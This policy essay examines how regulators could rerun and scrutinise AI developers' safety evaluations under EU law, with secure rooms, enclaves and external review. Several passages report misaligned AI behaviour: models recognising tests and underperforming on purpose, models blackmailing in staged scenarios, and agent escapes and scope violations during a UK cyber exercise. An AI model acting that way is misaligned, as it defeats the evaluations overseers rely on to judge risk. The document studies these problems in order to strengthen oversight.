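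The worry is that a regulator might leak confidential material to companies that sell AI models. EU law already addresses much of this risk. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the authorities that apply the Act to protect the confidential information they obtain. Under the recitals of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the article covers whatever signatories send the AI Office, so a package filed with a Model Report would have the same protection as the report. The European Commission's Regulation 2026/1755 extends the duty to outside experts whom the Commission appoints to run evaluations, and also holds them to the EU treaty's rule on professional secrecy. The Commission must assess experts' information security before appointing them and can end an appointment if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

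The main exception is for companies that the Commission is preparing to fine, which have a right to see the evidence against them. Suppose the Commission tells company A that its hacking test was too weak, partly because company B's test allowed far more tool calls. Under Article 8 of the regulation, A receives the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with B's secrets blacked out. Only a few outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the full file. A has to name them in advance, and they can't be its employees or tell it what they read. The Commission may require them to read some documents on its premises. In exceptional cases it can withhold a document even from them, if disclosure would hurt B more than help A's defence.

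Under Article 9, the Commission can ask B to justify its claim of secrecy for each document, supply a redacted version and briefly describe every passage it removed. If B doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. That should discourage companies from claiming an entire harness as a trade secret.

Experts will remember ideas from the documents they review even after returning them, and many people who can understand a frontier scaffold have worked for a frontier developer or soon will. If one of A's named experts joins A or a competitor within three years of the investigation, the expert may take the job but must inform the Commission and give assurances. The Future of Life Institute wanted a firmer rule for the Commission's own evaluators, banning them from joining a developer for 12 months after an appointment. Its aim was to stop evaluators from going easy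 on a future employer, though a ban would also protect secrets. The final regulation has no such ban, but it does require experts to declare their interests, which the institute had criticised the draft for omitting.

### Dangerous biology and working exploits

A working exploit or a good protocol for growing a pathogen is useful to anyone who wants to do harm, whereas a competitor's scaffold is useful to a handful of companies. Even if the regulator is honest, each extra copy of such dangerous material gives thieves another chance to steal it. METR, the research organisation that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, disclosed in a security update (METR, 2026) that attackers had stolen a key for using public AI models in March and had systematically probed its systems in May, trying to reach internal data through an entry point it had exposed by accident. METR believes they got nothing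 sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

Most of a package is harmless even when the test covers dangerous material. The settings, software environment and averaging code for a virology quiz look much like those for a history quiz. If the quiz is multiple choice, the company can remove the question text and send the letter the model picked each time, along with the correct letters. The regulator can then re-score the whole test without seeing the questions. In the invented hacking test, the company could remove the attack steps and send each attempt's final answer and number of tool calls. The regulator could still find the grader's problem with full stops and count how many attempts ended at the cap of 30 calls.

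Redaction works less well when somebody has to judge the text. A grader can't mark a written answer about pathogens if the answer has been removed, and nobody can spot a wrong answer key without reading the questions. Wrong keys are common enough to matter. An automated checker found 238 of them in cybersecurity benchmarks. So a few qualified people need to see the dangerous part, preferably in one place they can't remove it from. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that other fields already do this. For example, specialists who coordinate the repair of software flaws examine exploits before public disclosure.

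The EU's filing rules could block companies from submitting hacking tests. Article 14 of Regulation 2026/1755 treats a file sent to the Commission as not received if it contains "viruses, malware or other threats", and a faithful copy of a hacking test might well contain some. The Commission has to tell the sender and allow time to fix the problem, but a company can't remove the exploits without changing the test. The AI Office would need a separate, isolated channel for these submissions.

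The same article helps more when a company sends something that doesn't work, because an "inoperable or unusable" document also counts as not received. It is doubtful whether this covers code that opens normally but runs only on the company's own cluster.

### Questions that lose their value

A model scores 60% on the invented quiz of 200 questions about hacking. If half the questions leak and the next model, which is otherwise no better, memorises all the leaked answers, it will get those 100 right and 60 of the rest, for a score of 80%. The regulator could detect this by comparing the model's scores on the two halves, but only if the memorising was extensive. With 100 questions in each half, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about seven points. A model that had memorised a third of the leaked answers would show a gap of about 13 points, which might still be due to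 chance.

Leaked test questions do the most damage when they are harmful requests that a model is supposed to refuse, because a developer could train its model to refuse exactly those requests and little else. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, a 2025 transparency index found that no major developer adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with test questions.

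The risk that models will be trained on the test questions is a strong argument against publishing a test, but a fairly weak one against filing it with a regulator. The developer already has its own questions, so filing a copy gives it no new opportunity to train on them. A leak from the regulator would mainly contaminate other companies' models. The regulator can reduce that harm by keeping the questions on an isolated system and asking for new ones every year or two. However, replacing expert-written questions is expensive, and the new set may be easier or harder than the old one.

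### Tests that belong to somebody else

Developers don't write all their own tests. A biosecurity laboratory might license its questions to a developer on condition that the developer shows them to nobody else. The developer could then truthfully tell the regulator that it isn't allowed to send the questions, which are the most important file in the package.

For new contracts, the law can require developers to use only tests whose licences allow the regulator to see them. NICE's confidentiality argument against Eisai failed partly because its contract with the university did not expressly require secrecy, so a contract's wording matters. For older contracts, the developer could send the rest of the package and ask the laboratory to send the questions straight to the regulator. The EU would depend on the laboratory's goodwill here, because Article 91 lets the Commission request information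 from developers, but probably not from the people who write their tests.

A laboratory may hesitate to volunteer its questions for proceedings against a company. By doing so, it agrees under Article 9 that the Commission may open them to the process in Article 8, and experts hired by the accused company could then read them. A small laboratory that depends on selling unseen questions might stop licensing them to developers, leaving them to use something worse. The regulator could pay for access, or have the laboratory run that part of the test itself.

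Even evaluators who favour openness withhold some material. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, acknowledges that METR's report on the Hugging Face incident included a methods appendix but left out the prompts and code. Full openness is unrealistic, Cotra argues, because staff time is limited and redactions have to be negotiated. A regulator relying on such a report would have the same difficulty rerunning the work behind it as with a developer's report.

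### Tests the regulator wants to hide

The regulator may also want to try tasks that the developer has never seen. If it sends them to a model on the developer's servers, the developer could record them and use them to train its next model or to find out what the regulator was worried about. Even rerunning the developer's own test reveals something, since an engineer who sees the cap go from 30 calls to 100 can guess what the regulator is checking.

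Article 2 of Regulation 2026/1755 lets the Commission require a developer to turn off any logging that could track or record the Commission's access, as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. The Future of Life Institute supported this in its comments on the draft, because a developer that could watch the tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them. Signatories of the Code similarly promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside evaluators' test runs without the evaluators' permission.

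Turning off the logs has drawbacks. The regulator has to keep complete records itself, since nobody else will have them if the two sides later disagree about a score. The developer may also be less able to notice a misbehaving agent, and after this summer's escapes it would have good reason to object, so the regulator would need its own monitoring for any test that lets an agent act. The Commission also can't easily confirm that every log is off, because the developer owns the servers. For a very sensitive set of questions, it would be safer to run the model somewhere the developer doesn't control.

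Hidden tests also raise the fairness question from the Eisai case. A company's right to see the Commission's file doesn't cover internal documents, and a harness that the AI Office wrote for its own use might count as one. The company could then face a bad score it can't check. The regulation does let the Commission disclose what it needs to prove an infringement. A sensible compromise would let the company's named outside experts run the hidden test on the Commission's premises, without taking the questions away.

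### Choosing a remedy

Filing the complete package with a regulator bound to secrecy lets the regulator rerun the tests and vary them in any way, but it puts many companies' secrets in one place. Inspection at the developer's site avoids this and suits tests that run only on a private cluster. However, the company can watch what the inspectors try, and ten long runs with different settings could keep them there for weeks.

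A secure room is a place where reviewers can work but not copy anything. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose that reviewers log in to an environment run by an outside host, which records who opened what. An enclave provides similar protection through hardware. The processor encrypts the memory that a program is using, so that even the machine's owner can't read it, and produces a signed statement of which program is running. The developer checks the statement and releases its model to the program, and the regulator does the same with its questions. The program releases only the output they agreed on, such as 200 marks and a total. The Code already calls for signatories to use this kind of technology, where appropriate, to protect unreleased weights.

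An enclave is attractive when both sides have something to keep secret. But reviewers find many faults by reading odd-looking outputs, which they can't do if the enclave releases only scores. If it releases full transcripts, it reveals much of what it was meant to protect. A question-and-answer test is also easier to run in an enclave than an agent test with several networked machines.

Synthetic stand-ins are harmless tasks built like the real ones, such as questions about baker's yeast instead of a pathogen. They let a regulator check that a package runs, and they are safe to store anywhere. But they must be about as long and hard as the originals. If the stand-ins take ten tool calls each, raising the cap on calls from 30 to 100 will have no effect on them, and the regulator may wrongly conclude that the cap doesn't matter.

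| Remedy | Where it fits best | What the regulator can do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing under legal secrecy | Scaffolds, prompts and most ordinary tests | Everything, if it also has the model | One break-in exposes many companies |
| Inspection at the developer's site | Private clusters and the most dangerous material | Run and vary the original test | The developer controls the machines and sees what inspectors try |
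| Secure room | Hazardous questions and licensed tests | Read everything, and run the test if the room has the machines | Slow work, and people remember what they read |
| Enclave | A secret test on a secret model | Get a score that neither side can alter unnoticed | Faults are hard to find from marks alone |
| Independent party runs the code | Regulators without enough specialists | Read the party's findings and question it | The regulator depends on someone else's judgement and security |
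| Redacted data with working code | Multiple-choice tests and exact-match graders | Re-score and check the settings | Nobody checks the questions or the answer key |
| Synthetic stand-in tasks | Checking that a package works | Run and vary the pipeline | The score reveals little about the real ability |

Regulators can combine these protections. For a virology test, a company could file the harness with redacted results and substitute questions, and keep the real questions in a secure room where two or three cleared biologists could read them. The regulator would do most of its work in its own offices and use the secure room only to review the answer key and do the final rerun.

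### What METR could see and what it could publish

Review by an independent party has been tested the most in practice. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The company said it couldn't make everything relevant to safety public and wanted outsiders to examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. The first large result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

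METR had very broad access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes data on training runs and computing power, the scores of unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration.

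Readers can't see much of the evidence for this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that material had been redacted, and say whether its findings depended heavily on that material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret, which suggests that the short descriptions in the EU's Article 9 won't always be very informative.

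The missing material matters because an outside expert might have interpreted it differently. METR reports that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Mowshowitz notes that the redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks, the part a reader would most want when judging whether the acceleration will continue.

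METR still disagreed with the company despite the redactions. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had read the private version of the risk report, which gave it more information than a reader of the public version would have had.

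The number of redactions is a poor guide to how open a report is. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it received five passages that were missing from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) had no specific redactions to comment on in a February report, but that report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public saw only in summary. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but it redacted nothing from it. That review relied only on the internal risk report, so it probably contained fewer secrets to redact.

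In late November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a House of Commons committee, asked Anthropic for the full November assessment. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that a reason not to publish something does not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked to receive the assessment in confidence by 11 December.

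Byrne's distinction applies to runnable packages. Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions was that other developers might benefit from the material, but they would not benefit if a regulator kept its files secret. Anthropic had given METR access on terms the two negotiated. A regulator that has to negotiate access each time can expect similar redactions, so it needs the legal right to receive the unredacted package and to announce any refusal to provide it.

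Secrecy has drawbacks even when the regulator sees everything. Cotra argues that companies learn how to make their models safer mainly from each other's publications, because sharing details privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult. Published evidence also lets outside scientists judge whether the evaluators did a good job. The Future of Life Institute made a more modest request for a published summary of the findings of each Commission evaluation, with trade secrets removed, but the final regulation doesn't require one.

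### Should a claim weaken when its evidence is secret?

In May 2026, Vishwarupe and colleagues at Oxford proposed a conference standard that covers such cases by tying the strength of a safety claim to how far others can examine the evidence. Authors assign each claim in their inventory to one of three tiers.

- **Public.** Anyone can get the prompts, code, grading rules and data, or harmless substitutes for the data. The claim counts in full.
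- **Controlled.** Publication would be risky, so a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the material. The claim has strong but qualified support.
- **Restricted.** Not even a confidential panel can see the material. The claim may appear as background, but it can't support a conclusion that the model is below a threshold or safe to release.

Their invented paper makes three claims, one of each kind. It publishes the evidence that a model's refusal rate on a public test rose from 71% to 94%. A panel examines the claim that the model stays below a danger threshold, because the prompts are secret. The remark that 90 days of monitoring found no escalating incidents is restricted, so it serves only as context.

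The panel can decide that material is not sensitive enough for secrecy, because authors might otherwise choose whichever tier suits them. The conference picks the institution that hosts the review, so authors cannot choose a lenient one. Reviewers may not keep local copies, and they publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on how well the evidence supports the claim.

The rule would help a regulator by preventing a developer from getting full credit for a reassuring score while refusing to let anybody check it. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that if a company can't allow even a confidential review, this is "information about the claim" and no reason for an exemption.

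Other parts would need to change, including the ranking of public evidence above all other kinds. That ranking makes sense for a conference, which has to persuade readers who will never see the secret material. A regulator makes its own decision. If its staff have rerun a secret test and varied the settings, they have better grounds for trusting the score than they would with a public package that nobody has opened. A regulator should give a claim less weight only when the evidence is harder for the regulator itself to examine.

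The rule should also apply only to claims that a model is safe. In the Oxford version, restricted evidence can't support a finding that a model has crossed a danger threshold or a finding that it hasn't, which is reasonable for a scientific paper. But if a company reports that a test it can't show anyone suggests its model could help build a weapon, the regulator would be foolish to discount the warning, because the company has little to gain from making it up.

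METR's November assessment would probably belong in the controlled tier, since a qualified outsider saw the evidence and published an account of what was missing. Unlike in the Oxford scheme, METR both made the claim and examined the evidence, and no second group has checked its reading. A regulator could send one or two of its own people to check that reading against the same data.

The Oxford scheme would struggle to find enough reviewers. It excludes academics who have received money from a frontier developer in the past two years, and reviewers must step aside from any submission by someone they have co-written with in the past five years. The Future of Life Institute, which also wants stricter rules eventually, would let people join the Commission's pool of evaluators straight from AI companies until August 2028, because there are so few qualified candidates. The institute's approach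 looks more practical for a new office that has to read those companies' secret code, provided that nobody reviews a former employer.

Vishwarupe and colleagues give live tests of whether a model can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons as an example of evidence that may be too sensitive even for confidential review. If a regulator applied the restricted tier strictly to these tests, it would have the least usable evidence about the gravest risks. Few tests should be inaccessible to the regulator, since officials can travel to the material and obtain security clearance. Access is harder when another country's government has classified a test's contents. The AI Office could then ask that country's AI security institute to run the package and vouch for the result, and give the claim less weight than if its own staff had run it.

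## What rerunning cannot show and what the alternatives offer

A regulator that has the package, the snapshot and permission to read everything can still misjudge a model. A rerun shows whether the score is right and how much it depends on the settings, but not whether the developer chose a sensible test or whether the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Some critics would therefore rather spend the effort on other kinds of scrutiny.

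### A faithful rerun of the wrong test

A test has *construct validity* if it measures what its users think it measures. Suppose all 500 tasks in the invented hacking test require the model to find a flaw in some software. Real intruders often talk an employee into giving them a password instead. A model that is mediocre at finding flaws but very good at deceiving people would score 20%, and about 20% in every rerun.

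Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities is reassuring only if a model that fails the test tasks is also unable to cause the harm another way. They want regulators to make developers list the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify each one to outside experts, and to halt development if the justifications are inadequate. For an existing model, the assumptions are that the developer has considered all the relevant threats, that the test tasks are good substitutes for the dangerous ones, and that the testers brought out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, since evaluators can learn what attackers know. They find it much less clear how anyone could do so for an AI system acting on its own, which might use a method no human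 has thought of.

Code helps with some of these assumptions more than others. A variation test can disprove the assumption about full ability, because if a new scaffold adds ten points, the testers had missed something. Reading the task files would reveal that no task involves persuading anyone, which a reader could easily miss if a report only said "realistic intrusion tasks". But no harness tests for threats that its makers overlooked. A list of assumptions is therefore worth having even when the regulator has the code, and it takes little time to write. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, already partly does this by dividing its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims, one of which is that the company's threat modelling is sufficient.

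Tests can also be too easy. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed, and METR could not use these results to put an upper limit on its abilities. Rerunning the 38 tasks would not have helped, because METR needed harder ones. A regulator in the same position would also need harder tasks, but having a working harness to run them in would save time.

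Cotra doubts that checking companies' claims should come first. On the risk of losing control of AI, Cotra considers the claims too vague to verify or disprove, and wants outside investigators to produce new evidence instead. This argument is persuasive for a claim such as "our model is well aligned", but less so for a score of 20% against a threshold of 30%, which is specific enough to disprove. Checking claims and producing new evidence also require some of the same tools, because investigators need software to test a new hypothesis about a model.

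### Models that recognise a test

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) raises a more basic objection, which is that even the best-designed behavioural tests can't establish that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that hides a bad tendency during a test leaves the same record as a model that never had it. In support, the paper cites experiments in which models from several companies resorted to blackmail in staged scenarios and distinguished between tests and real use. Anthropic's August report also lists as a limitation that its models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

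Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't repeat the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence wouldn't support the claim even when the check succeeds. A runnable package can fix the first weakness but not the second.

How much this matters for a cyber threshold is debatable. Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests can show that an ability is present and are often adequate for narrow limits on ability. But they include limits on catastrophic capability among the claims that tests can't support. The hacking claim falls somewhere between the two. A score of 34% proves that the model can solve a third of the tasks, but a score of 20% doesn't fully prove that it can't solve that many.

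With the code, a regulator can at least look for clues that might let the model recognise the test. The prompt may describe the task as an exercise, or the practice server may be called "target-1". Staff can remove such clues inside a sealed sandbox and run the tasks again. If the score rises from 20% to 31%, the model may have scored lower the first time because it recognised the test, although the new wording might have made the tasks clearer. A score that stays at 20% does not rule this out, because the model may have recognised the test by other means.

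Evaluators can also examine the model's written reasoning. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an automated review of the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose, and it exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results might be misleading. Its answers, which no program could have supplied, raised METR's confidence in the results.

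Seth and Sankarapu would go further and ask developers for evidence from inside the model. One source is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. For a claim such as "the model reliably refuses to help make bioweapons", their proposed pilot has the developer supply a probe, an experiment that disables parts of the model to find which ones its refusals depend on, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. A verifier then tries to reproduce all three in an enclave, on a computing budget fixed beforehand, and publishes the outcome either way.

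The verifier in this scheme follows the developer's published code, so a paper about the limits of testing in effect proposes a kind of runnable submission. Seth and Sankarapu think current enclaves can handle probes on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not the full set of experiments on models with more than 405 billion. They also admit that a probe may reproduce perfectly and still measure the wrong thing.

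### Tuning to the filed version

A developer that knows which test the regulator will rerun has a reason to do well on that specific test. Cotra points out that outsiders already struggle to tell whether training has just taught models to game alignment benchmarks. Seth and Sankarapu expect the same pressure on any verification protocol, including their own. In the hacking example, a developer could train its model to give up on tasks that resemble the 500 it filed, without reducing the rest of the model's hacking ability.

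A developer could tune its model to score low on the test's tasks without filing anything, because it wrote the test. Filing makes the temptation stronger but also makes the tuning easier to detect. Suppose the regulator writes 100 new tasks, runs them in the filed harness and gets 32%, where the old tasks gave 20%. The standard error of the gap is about five points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the new tasks may just be easier. To find out, the regulator can run both sets on an older model that the developer trained before it wrote the test. If the older model does equally well on both, tuning becomes the most likely explanation. Without the developer's harness, the regulator would have changed the software along with the tasks and could not tell which change caused the gap.

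The same harness could narrow the regulator's own thinking. An official who sees a cap of 30 tool calls will probably ask whether it should be 100, and may never ask why the test consists of isolated break-ins. Health economics offers some reassurance, since NICE's reviewers often produced their preferred version of the main result, but they were still altering the company's model. Seth and Sankarapu worry about a longer-term version of this problem, in which regulators accept a convenient kind of evidence and carry it into later rules. They present this as a reasonable expectation and don't claim proof.

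As a simple precaution, before anyone opens the package, two or three officials can sketch the test they would have wanted. If their sketch tests for deceiving employees and the package doesn't, they have found the gap with an afternoon's work. A harder problem is that a small office could spend all its time on reruns and never build a test of its own.

### Six ways to check one claim

Suppose the developer claims that its model is below the cyber threshold because it scored 20% on 500 tasks, but the claim has four problems. The grader rejects answers with full stops. The model would score 34% without the combined limits on tool calls and tokens. No task involves deceiving a person. The model underperforms when it recognises a test. The table shows which kinds of scrutiny would probably reveal each problem.

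| Kind of scrutiny | Faulty grader | Tight limits | Missing kind of attack | Model recognises the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller written report | No, unless the developer has noticed | Gives the limits, seldom their effect | Yes, if it describes the tasks in detail | Only if the developer looked for it |
| Raw trajectories | Yes | Shows which attempts ran out | Yes | Sometimes, from the written reasoning |
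| External evaluators with deep access | Yes, if they see the logs | Yes | Yes, if they have time to write tests | The best chance, but no guarantee |
| Outside review of the safety argument | Unlikely | Can question them | Yes | Can question the evidence |
| Government's own tests | No, but they don't use that grader | Yes, if they set generous limits | Yes, if they cover it | Sometimes |
| Runnable package and snapshot | Yes | Yes, and measures the effect | Yes, but someone must write new tasks | Sometimes, by removing clues |

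A **fuller report** is the easiest improvement to make, and it is the only item in the table that explains why the developer chose this test and this threshold. If the developer also submitted code, reviewers could read the settings from the files instead of the report, but they would still need the report for the developer's reasons.

**Raw trajectories** probably offer the most for the least work. They reveal the grader's fault and show how many attempts the limits cut short. The main difficulty is reading them at scale. Anthropic's first search for past break-ins by Claude relied on an AI agent to look through the transcripts, and it missed one of the four cases. According to Anthropic, staff found the overlooked transcripts only while assembling material to share with METR, an outside organization. Trajectories are more useful with code, since the grader allows exact re-scoring and the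 harness can show what would have happened after the limit.

#### External evaluators and their access

The findings of **external evaluators** depend on how much access the developer gives them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access. At AL1, evaluators can query the model and get minimal information about it. AL2 adds partial access to the model's internals, such as the probability it gives each possible next word, and lets evaluators train it further on their own data. AL3 adds full access to the internals and comprehensive information, including the design of the scaffold, the developer's full evaluation reports and its red-teaming transcripts. The EU Code requires "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the Code's phrase "best practice",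 AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative".

Deeper access helps most when a model is hiding an ability, which is the problem a rerun handles worst. Further training may bring out the ability when no prompt would. But evaluators with such access could leak a company's designs or the weak points in its safeguards, and someone at the company has to supervise them.

Time matters as much as access. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 had one week. Charnock and colleagues explain that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build a scaffold or rerun what failed. Having a working harness from the start would save a good part of that time. Evaluators who work inside the company could use the harness there, so filing it would mainly help with questions that come up after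 they leave.

#### Reviewing the argument

An **outside review** examines whether the evidence supports the conclusion. METR's October 2026 review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report shows what this can do with little access. Jurkovic and colleagues, who called their review relatively lightweight, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models had been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They thought the report fell far short of what was needed to confidently rule out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Anthropic's feedback led to small changes in the review's wording and method but not in its conclusions.

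A review like this would probably catch the missing kind of attack, since an experienced reader would ask about it, but it would almost certainly miss the full stops. It is also fairly cheap and can improve the document. After reviewing a different section of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version in the ways METR's updated review had anticipated.

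Code would let reviewers check the scores that an argument depends on, but much of a risk report isn't based on code. One of Anthropic's claims is based on its experience with earlier models, and nobody can rerun that experience. For that kind of claim, reviewers learn more from internal data and interviews, like those METR had for its November assessment of the company's research.

#### The government's own tests

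**Government tests** don't depend on the developer's choices, so they are the best protection against a badly chosen test. If one shows that the model is over the threshold, it hardly matters whether the developer's 20% was accurate. But they are expensive to build and can have faults of their own.

Evaluations can also do harm, as AISI's hacking exercise did in July. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

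The developer's code is most useful here when the scores differ. If the government gets 33% and the company gets 20%, the two sides can argue about whose test is better. Someone who has both sets of evaluation code can run each side's tasks in the other's scaffold and see whether the gap comes from the tasks or the scaffold.

### The program the SEC wanted

American financial regulators once proposed a rule much like this one but failed to get it adopted. An asset-backed security pays investors out of the income from a pool of loans, such as mortgages, and its "waterfall" sets who gets paid first. For example, the loans might be expected to bring in $8 million a month, with $5 million for senior investors and $3 million for junior ones. If defaults cut the income to $6 million, the senior investors still get $5 million and the junior ones get $1 million. Real waterfalls are far more complicated,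 and after the 2008 crisis the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) concluded that investors had lacked the tools to understand the risks.

The SEC (2010) proposed that issuers file these payment rules as downloadable Python source code. Investors would have entered their own assumptions about defaults, interest rates and early repayment to see how their bond would perform, which is effectively a variation test.

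The industry strongly opposed the waterfall program requirement. Asset Securitization Report's *Bridging Waterfall Gap Between Issuers and Investors Faces Big Hurdles* found the complaints about it shriller than those about a rule that would have made issuers keep 5% of each offering. Kirkland & Ellis' *Taking the Plunge* (2010) warned of "substantial difficulty, significant cost and unsettling potential liability". The SEC left the requirement out of the revised package of reforms it issued in August 2011 (SEC, 2011). It planned to propose the program again later, according to Bubb's *The SEC's Waterfall Software Development Proposal* (2015), but never adopted it.

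Bubb, a law professor, argued that the program would have solved no real problem. Issuers already had to disclose the loan data and the payment rules, so investors could build their own models or buy software from specialist firms. Intex, the best known of these firms, was paying Bubb as a consultant and would presumably have lost business under the rule. Bloomberg, a competitor that later added Python tools to its own product, supported the proposal. Neither Bubb nor Bloomberg was neutral, but Bubb has a point that a regulator should ask who can supply the software most cheaply.

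Usually only the developer can supply a working copy of an AI safety test. No outside firm sells copies of a company's private evaluation, and the published description rarely contains enough detail to build one. Issuers would also have had to write new software for the SEC, whereas an AI developer has already run the program that produced its score.

The objections about liability apply more readily to AI submissions. An issuer would have worried about the consequences if its program conflicted with its contract, and an AI developer will worry about submitting a package that conflicts with its report. A rule should specify how the regulator will treat an honest mismatch. The dispute over Python is another reason not to require developers to use particular software.

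### Smaller developers

The same filing requirement would burden small companies much more than large ones. Under the earlier guess of 15 evaluations and two weeks' work on each, a first submission would take 30 weeks of an engineer's time. A company with 100 engineers working on evaluations could finish it in a day or two. A company with three would need ten weeks, a delay that could benefit its larger rivals.

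A size threshold would exempt small companies from the requirement. California's heavier duties already start at $500 million in annual revenue, which is easy to check. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, because a young company with no customers can train a capable model, and training is getting cheaper. A threshold based on computing power is tied more closely to the model itself, though it will also miss some capable models as methods improve.

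A risk threshold fits the purpose better but is somewhat circular, because the evaluation is how everybody finds out whether the model is risky. A developer whose faulty grader produced a low score would be exempt from the rule that might have exposed the fault. The regulator could avoid this by basing the exemption on a short test it runs itself, or by exempting only models far below the threshold. If the limit were 30%, a model that scored 2% could still be under it after most of the faults in the hacking example were corrected, but a model that scored 20% could not.

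Charnock and colleagues similarly suggest the lightest level of access for minor updates and low-risk models, and the deepest where a model's abilities have increased sharply or the decision to release it depends on the results. That last criterion would also suit a code requirement. Under it, a small developer that doesn't rely on a low score to justify weaker safeguards would have no code to file.

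Many small developers would also find the work easier than the 30-week figure would imply. If they use public tests in a public harness, most of the package already exists, and they mainly need to save the logs, settings and software environment. Publishing the model's weights also solves the problem of access to the snapshot, because the regulator can download and keep the model.
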